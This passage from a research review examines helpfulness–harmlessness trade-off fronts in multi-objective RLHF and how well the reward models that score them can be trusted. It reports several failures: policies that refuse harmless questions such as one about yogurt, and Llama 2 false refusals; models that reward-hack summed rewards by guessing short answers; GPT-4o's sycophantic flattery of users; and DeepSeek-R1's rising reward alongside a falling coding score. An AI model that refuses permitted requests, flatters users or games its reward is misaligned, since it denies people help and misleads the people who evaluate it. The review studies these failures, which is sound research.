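Lee and colleagues applied the design to fronts in October 2026. They trained Llama-2-7B policies on the two public GPT-2-large scorers, using their own method, MAESTRO, and several rivals. MAESTRO is the single policy that reads the weight for each objective from the prompt, and it trains more on the weights where it currently performs worst. Lee and colleagues then rescored each policy's existing responses with reward models that no method had trained on, including a harmlessness model that Corrêa published in 2023. Only the scorers changed, so any change in the fronts must come from them.

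MAESTRO kept the outermost front on both Anthropic's prompts and BeaverTails. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) trains the policy to imitate responses that earned the scores written in the prompt, instead of using reinforcement learning. Its front fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

Lee and colleagues think this ties RiC unusually closely to the scorers it learned from. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The opposite is also plausible, because reinforcement learning actively searches for high scores and so has more opportunity than imitation to find a scorer's mistakes.

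The collapse also did not overturn a strong result. On BeaverTails, with the training scorers, RiC already had the smallest hypervolume of the five methods in the comparison:

| Method | Hypervolume with the training scorers |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 |
| Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups | 9.5 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.8 |
| Panacea, one model with adjustable internal weights | 7.7 |
| RiC | 6.6 |

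Two years earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues had treated RiC as the state of the art. They compared their own method with it and left out rewarded soups, on the grounds that RiC had already outperformed that method. The ranking of RiC and rewarded soups had therefore changed between studies before anyone introduced a new scorer. Differences in base models, data and tuning can evidently matter as much as the choice of scorer.

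#### The yogurt question

On Anthropic's prompts, the policies trained by every method refused questions that carry no risk, such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", when harmlessness had a high weight. The training scorer gave these refusals positive scores, but the held-out scorer gave them negative ones. As the weight on harmlessness rose through the upper half of its range, the held-out scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness got worse.

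This is over-optimisation caused by raising the harmlessness weight. A higher weight increases the optimisation pressure on the harmlessness scorer, much as longer training would, and past some point the policy gains only from the scorer's bias towards refusals, as expected from the three-policy example. On the held-out scores, policies in the upper half of the front are worse on both objectives than policies with a more moderate weight, so nobody should choose them. A developer who saw only the training scores would mistake them for a range of increasingly cautious assistants.

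The joint decline is better evidence than the change of sign, because the decline depends only on differences between policies, while the sign depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

The held-out harmlessness scorer may also be biased. Refusing to discuss yogurt is unhelpful but harmless, so a scorer that gives the refusal a lower harmlessness score may be responding to its unhelpfulness. In that case, true harmlessness would stay level as the weight rises, and the extra refusals would reduce helpfulness without reducing harm.

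Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison, because its prompts are harmful and refusing is the correct response. That is true of many of the prompts, but one that they print asks which animals the user can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the MAESTRO policy lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it lists similar animals and adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says only that it can't answer. Hunting is legal in many places, and the equal-weights answer is arguably the safest useful one. BeaverTails can hide needless refusals too, because these make up a smaller part of the average.

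### Conflict in the scorers and conflict in the task

The shape of a front between helpfulness and harmlessness may come partly from the scorers rather than from the two goals. To measure how far two scorers conflict, Lee and colleagues took responses from the model before any reinforcement learning and counted how often both scorers ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scorers would agree half the time.

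| Prompts | Scorers | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% |
| Anthropic | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% |
| Reddit posts | OpenAssistant's general reward model and faithfulness | 43.8% |

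The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagree on about three pairs in four, and the rate is almost identical on Anthropic's prompts and on BeaverTails. If the task caused the conflict, the scorers should disagree much less on Anthropic's prompts. Most of that dataset consists of helpfulness conversations, where a good answer is usually harmless as well, while BeaverTails is full of dangerous requests.

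The scorers' accuracy supports the same conclusion. Suppose each is right 73% of the time, roughly as Ray2333 reports, and their errors are independent. When the two objectives favour the same response, the scorers agree on 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61% of pairs. When the objectives conflict, they agree on 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%. So agreement would not fall below 39% even if the objectives conflicted on every pair. Even with a conflict on every pair, the scorers would have to be about 85% accurate for agreement to fall to 26%.

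Noisy labels could hide an accuracy of 85%. A true conflict on every pair is much harder to believe, since it would have to include questions like the one about yogurt. More likely, the scorers err in opposite directions, one favouring answers and the other refusals, as did the reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on the same data. The percentages may also include pairs of responses to different prompts, whose scores are not strictly comparable, so the exact figure matters less than how far it is from 50%.

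Some of the conflict is real, because a full answer to a question about making a weapon is both helpful in the narrow sense and harmful, however good the scorers are. But the fronts that researchers draw with this pair of scorers probably exaggerate how much helpfulness a safer assistant has to give up on ordinary questions. Researchers could directly measure how often people's own judgements conflict by using labels like those in Safe RLHF, where people ranked the same pairs of answers separately for each quality.

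The summarisation results also suggest that a front's shape depends on the choice of scorer. With the small GPT-2 model scoring summary quality, MAESTRO's policies spread out along a short front, although many of the points were dominated by others. Lee and colleagues then replaced that model with OpenAssistant's reward model, keeping the same posts and faithfulness scorer. MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, with nearly identical summaries at every weight. Even training a separate policy for each weight produced only a slight spread. The quality and faithfulness scorers agreed at almost the same rate before and after the change (43.6% and 43.8%), so their agreement rate would not have predicted the smaller spread.

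### Which judges other studies have used

Many papers on trade-offs score the finished policies with the same reward models that trained them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, scored their policies this way and then also used a different judge. Their method, GAPO, works out how each objective would change the policy's parameters, rescales those changes, and combines them into a step that should improve every objective at once, rather than adding up the scores. A setting called p controls the rescaling. They trained policies based on Mistral-7B with the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The scores below come from those two models, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is safer.

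| Policy | Helpfulness, PKU prompts | Harmlessness, PKU prompts | Helpfulness, Anthropic prompts | Harmlessness, Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

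The policy trained on harmlessness alone refuses most prompts, and the cost model rates over 99% of its responses harmless. The policy trained on helpfulness alone has the highest helpfulness score on the kind of prompt it trained on, but on Anthropic's prompts it scores about 3 points lower than GAPO, which was also trained for harmlessness. Both sets of prompts use the same scorer, so changing the prompts alone can change how the policies rank.

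The training scorers gave the two GAPO settings similar scores, averaging 11.19 and 11.23 on Anthropic's prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare each policy's responses with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness. GPT-4o rated p = 1 well above p = 2. Both the judge and the prompts had changed, so either could explain the larger difference. The team used GPT-4o to check individual policies, but drew the front for the version of GAPO that accepts user weights with the training scorers.

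Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca policy with 4-billion-parameter reward models built from Qwen3. They then scored whole trade-off fronts with reward models based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, because human raters would have been expensive. Their method prepares a policy for best-of-n sampling by teaching it to write varied responses, so that a user who wants helpfulness and a user who wants harmlessness can each find a good one among four. By the larger models' scores, its front was better than that of ordinary training when the policy drew four responses, but no better when it drew one.

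A larger model makes fewer mistakes in learning from labels, and a gold-reward test detects this kind of error. It is less useful against errors from other sources. For example, reward models inherit some of their preferences from the base model, and both sets of scorers come from the Qwen family. The experiment also put little optimization pressure on the scorers during training. Takakura and colleagues held the policy to a KL divergence of about 0.1 from its starting model, while even choosing the best of four responses amounts to about 0.64. A front that survives re-scoring at a divergence of 0.1 could still fail when the policy moves further from its starting model.

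In these three studies, the leading method stayed first when a second judge scored the results. The second judge did make one weak method look much weaker, and it separated two variants that the training scorers had rated almost equally. Three studies are few, though, and in each one the researchers chose the judges that tested their own method. The yogurt refusals also show that a ranking can stay the same even when every method in it has learned the same fault from a shared training scorer.

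A reward model from another developer isn't necessarily independent of the one used in training. Many public reward models are trained on Anthropic's comparisons, so a second scorer may well have learned from them too. Before relying on a held-out scorer, a researcher could test it on cases where the right judgment is known, such as refusals of safe questions. If the scorer also rewards those refusals, the researcher can't use it to detect that fault in a policy.

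### When the scores are right and the sum is wrong

A trade-off can go wrong even if every score is exact. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with two rewards. The first is 1 if the final answer is correct, and the second is 1 if the response is shorter than 200 tokens. A program can check both, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model gets right at least once in four attempts.

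| Reward during training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| The lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is right | 0.581 | 175 |

When trained on the plain sum, the model stopped working through the problems and just guessed. For example, a smaller model from the same family had to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. After training on the sum, it answered "1" in 8 tokens.

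The sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. The short answer always gets its point, while a careful attempt may fail. Short, correct solutions would get both points, but they are rare early in training, and once the model has switched to guessing, it no longer produces the reasoning that could develop into them. Li, Woo and colleagues prove for a simplified model with two rewards that any rule that treats the rewards alike leads the model to the easier one, wherever training starts.

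Reducing the weight on brevity may not fix the problem, because the training algorithm can cancel the change. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, four are short and brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the long ones get 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short responses are normalized to +1 and the long ones to −1. A weight of 0.5 gives the same normalized values.

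This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the algorithm that skips the division also collapsed with equal weights. But the division can make a stated weight of 10% act like a much larger one on hard prompts. In a second experiment, the extra reward went to any answer below zero. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked for the 4-billion-parameter model, which reached a pass@4 of 0.616. With the same weights, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers almost every time and had a pass@4 of 0.040.

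Taking the lower of the two rewards also failed. It gives nothing for a short wrong answer, but it also gives nothing for a long correct one, so early in training, a lucky guess was one of the few ways to earn any reward. A constrained method adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues did no better, with a pass@4 of 0.222. The rule that worked gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. It lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, and it shortened the responses by 44%.

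In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed the same failure with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one training run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their remedy adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

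For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 37.5% with fixed weights to 60.7%. But compliance with the format fell from 94.4% to 70.2%, and the length score dropped by a similar amount. If all three rewards mattered equally, the fixed weights would have given the better model. At least in this case, Yuan and colleagues corrected a sum of rewards that did not reflect their own view that accuracy matters most. The improvement was clearer on a second model, from DeepSeek, where accuracy rose by almost 3 points and the other two scores barely changed.

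Helpfulness and harmlessness can be just as unequal in difficulty. At an early stage of Anthropic's project, Bai and colleagues found that a policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in their data while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Their explanation was that a policy can score well on a red-teaming prompt just by replying "I can't answer that", which takes little skill, whereas being helpful is hard. They partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

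The rule that fixed the mathematics models is hard to apply to helpfulness and harmlessness, because it needs one reward that always comes first. If harmlessness counted only when a response was helpful, refusing a dangerous request would earn nothing. Counting helpfulness only when a response was harmless would resemble the safety threshold in Llama 2, and which answers could earn credit for helpfulness would still depend on a harmlessness model that overrates refusals.

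## What people found in the trained systems

Rescoring a policy with a second reward model cannot reveal a fault that both models share. People sometimes find such faults by comparing responses in a planned evaluation or by noticing that a finished system behaves badly. A planned comparison is direct evidence that one policy is better than another, but it is usually small and reflects the raters' tastes. Incident reports come from real development and use, but they seldom include a comparison system that differs only in the suspected cause.

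### Smaller gains than the scorers predicted

In a 2022 Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two versions of a language model at once and choose between their replies at every turn. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A gap of 174 Elo points and a gap of 1 in reward score both correspond to a 73% win rate, so they could compare the reward model's predictions with people's choices on the same scale.

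The crowdworkers' ratings rose substantially during training, but the reward model had predicted a much larger rise. The two agreed that training improved the policy and disagreed about how much. Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons:

- The conversations differed. For the prediction, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' test, the two policies wrote all the replies.
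- Score gaps may not add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, each wins 88% of the time, and the model predicts that A will beat C 98% of the time. The real figure may be lower.
- The reward model may overrate the kind of reply that the policy has learned to write.

To separate these explanations, the researchers had the reward model score the same conversations that the crowdworkers had judged. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy, which had therefore come from the difference in conversations. They then recalculated the Elo scores using only which reply the reward model preferred in each comparison, not by how much, and this made little difference. In the remaining discrepancy, the reward model and people disagreed about the same replies. Only this part is clear evidence of over-optimisation, though a front plotted on held-out prompts can also be misleading because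 of the difference in conversations.

Crowdworkers also compared two policies in a controlled test of Anthropic's weekly data collection. The team trained both for helpfulness, with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only replies from the initial model, while the other was an even mixture that included replies from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

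These raters came from the same pool as the people who labelled the training data, so their ratings can't expose habits the whole pool shares. The results also depended on the prompts. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose ideal exchanges, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' replies with those of two policies. The policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness beat the writers 56% of the time, and the one trained only for helpfulness did so 51% of the time. These win rates were somewhat inconsistent with the other Elo rankings, presumably because the writers' prompts differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations.

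People also miss errors. One policy explained the origin of the word "gaol" with mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would need a reference book to spot. Bai and colleagues warn that people giving feedback stop penalising errors once they become this subtle.

In the Safe RLHF project, Dai and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare four models: the starting model (Alpaca-7B) and the policies from three successive rounds of training (Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3). The table shows Beaver-v3's Elo lead over Alpaca-7B and the win rate that each lead implies.

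| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |

Crowdworkers labelled 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% of Beaver-v3's. The project's reward and cost models matched people's ordering of these first and last models, scoring Beaver-v3 as more helpful and less harmful. But this was an easy test, because almost any scorer should detect a difference that large. Each round also brought new prompts, labels and reward models, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most.

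Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third round of RLHF onwards. GPT-4 judged the lead to be smaller, with a win rate of just over 60% for the latest version of Llama 2. Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,200 helpfulness prompts. Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

The ranking was the same for all three judges, but there was almost no lead when people judged. Different prompts and the treatment of ties may explain some of the difference between the human result and the others. Llama 2's win rate with human judges was 36% when Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2, and 44% when it gave ChatGPT no system prompt.

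### Caution that scored well

Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These replies greatly limited the policies' usefulness despite their high harmlessness scores, and Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

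The harmlessness scores may have been right, since advising an annoyed person to see a therapist does little harm, and a policy that gives this advice is hard to provoke into a more harmful reply. But the reward signal did not train the policies to do more than avoid harm.

Bai and colleagues trace this to the red-teaming data. Workers picked the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained hardly any examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Such an answer might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the team called "hostage negotiation".

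Bai and colleagues had trouble collecting better data. When they tried asking workers to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply, some workers found the task confusing and made mistakes. As a partial remedy, they trained on more helpfulness prompts. In the final training run, the policy got better at giving higher probability to the preferred reply in helpfulness comparisons but not in harmlessness comparisons, and they suspect that the emphasis on helpfulness prompts was responsible.

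Meta saw a milder form of over-caution in Llama 2. The company fine-tuned six versions of the model with the same helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, the reward models gave the versions much higher safety scores on average and about the same helpfulness scores.

People who chatted with the models noticed that the versions trained on more safety data were more conservative. Meta therefore trained a classifier to count needless, or "false", refusals. Even with all the safety data, these made up only about 0.05% of replies to ordinary helpfulness prompts. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On both sets, the rate rose with the amount of safety data.

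Two of Meta's examples show how the reward models scored such replies. In the first, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. In the second, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like.

| Safety data used | Pizza: safety | Pizza: helpfulness | Dessert: safety | Dessert: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
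| 10% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

When trained with all the safety data, the model declined the pizza invitation and said that strong opinions about pizza were unsuitable for a professional setting. It answered the dessert question with a warning against sexual activity with a pan, and the safety reward model scored this reply higher than any other answer to that question. The reward model also scored the reply from the model trained with 10% of the safety data, which described a sexual act and added advice about consent, above the reply from the model trained with none, which wrongly but harmlessly described a spicy Thai dish.

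The helpfulness model scored the pizza refusal 0.80 lower than the reply from the version without safety data. But if every false refusal lowered the score by that much and 0.05% of replies were false refusals, the average would fall by only 0.0004. The average helpfulness score could therefore stay level even when the reward model penalises false refusals. A developer plotting these six versions would see no trade-off unless the test prompts included enough borderline questions.

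Human safety ratings can miss false refusals for a similar reason. Meta's raters judged several companies' models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, where declining is often the right response. On their five-point scale, the two lowest scores meant a safety violation, and the higher scores depended partly on helpfulness. Falcon, another chat model, had about as few violations as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, but its average rating was much lower because its replies were often too short to be useful.

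### When user approval became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

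This can happen in a weighted sum even if the primary signal is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. The frank reply has the higher total only if user feedback has less than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch were positive, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

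The reversal was quick:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Judged that the behaviour fell short and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI soon preferred the old one. The trial measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the update had used as a reward, so in this respect it was like scoring a policy with the reward model that trained it. Human judgement is a weak check on a reward if both favour the same things for the same reasons.

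OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said behaviour problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

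The evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence that the model changed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. Comparing the updated model with an otherwise identical one trained without the feedback signal would show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a model.

### A rising reward and a falling coding score

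*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in training a reasoning model with a helpfulness reward model. The reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek checked the policy's solutions against test cases, so the coding score did not depend on the helpfulness model or on the DeepSeek-V3 judgements that model had learned from.

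Guo and colleagues interpret this as *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits faults in a reward model. That is plausible, but a falling coding score is not enough to establish it. The helpfulness model learned only from questions that did not require step-by-step reasoning, so training on its reward might have improved everyday answers while the policy lost skill at programming. This trade-off between objectives could arise even if the helpfulness scores were accurate. People would have to compare everyday answers from earlier and later in training to tell the two explanations apart.

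DeepSeek responded by limiting how long the policy trained on learned rewards. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the team used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400. For mathematics, coding and logic, the team used rule-based checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. The KL coefficient in the first stage was only 0.001, the same as Anthropic's in 2022, and the last stage kept most of the first stage's settings. The limit on steps therefore probably restrained the policy more than the KL penalty did.

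| Test | Before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The finished model avoided the decline in coding. But the last stage also included rule-based training on coding problems, so these figures don't show that 400 steps is a safe limit in general. The two chat benchmarks are weak evidence of what people prefer, because a language model judged both. DeepSeek had also used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect the labels for its helpfulness model, so the reward may have been unusually close to what that benchmark measures.

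On 24 January 2025, about a week after its release, R1 tied for first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena. Voters compared R1 with other companies' models and didn't see its earlier versions. They liked the finished model, but we can't tell from their votes whether the helpfulness reward improved it or when more training would have made it worse.

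Guo and colleagues still list reward hacking as an unsolved problem for tasks such as writing, where no reliable rule can check the answer. For those tasks, they used human annotation to create examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

### How much of a front people have rated

None of the evaluations by Anthropic, Peking University and Meta described here had people rate policies across the full range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic came closest by having crowdworkers rate two kinds of policy at each model size, those trained only for helpfulness and those trained for both objectives, on both qualities. The helpfulness-only policies were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, while those trained for both were much less harmful and still very helpful. Two settings can show that a trade-off exists, but not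 how it varies between them.

In Safe RLHF, people compared four models from successive rounds of training, so their judgments show progress over time rather than the effect of weighting the cost model differently. Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost model, but they used GPT-4, not people, to compare each policy with Alpaca-7B on both objectives.

| Weight on cost | Result according to GPT-4 |
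|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.5 | Helpfulness improved at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 or 2 | Both improved, but by less than with the adjusted weight |
| 5, 10 or 100 | Harmlessness improved at the expense of helpfulness |
| Adjusted during training | Best balance of the two |

This result supports adjusting the weight, but people did not check the order of the policies. When people and GPT-4 compared Beaver-v3 with Alpaca-7B, they agreed on which was better, but the implied win rates for helpfulness differed by 9 points. A difference that large could change the order of policies with similar results. Meta's six versions of Llama 2 are another possible series, but their average scores came from reward models.

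Having people rate a whole front would take a lot of work, but large developers have done more. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points. At that precision, comparing 11 policies with a common reference on two objectives would take 8,800 judgements. Meta collected roughly 12,500 for its comparison with ChatGPT alone, because three people compared the responses to each of roughly 4,200 prompts.

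A 5-point margin of error might be too wide to distinguish neighbouring policies, and halving it would take four times as many judgements. Raters also agree less when the choice is close. Meta measured agreement between raters using Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On helpfulness, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models had similar win rates, as neighbours on a front often would. A test needing fewer judgements would have people compare a few widely spaced policies, including some from the high-harmlessness end, where Lee and colleagues found that both qualities got worse when measured with held-out scorers.
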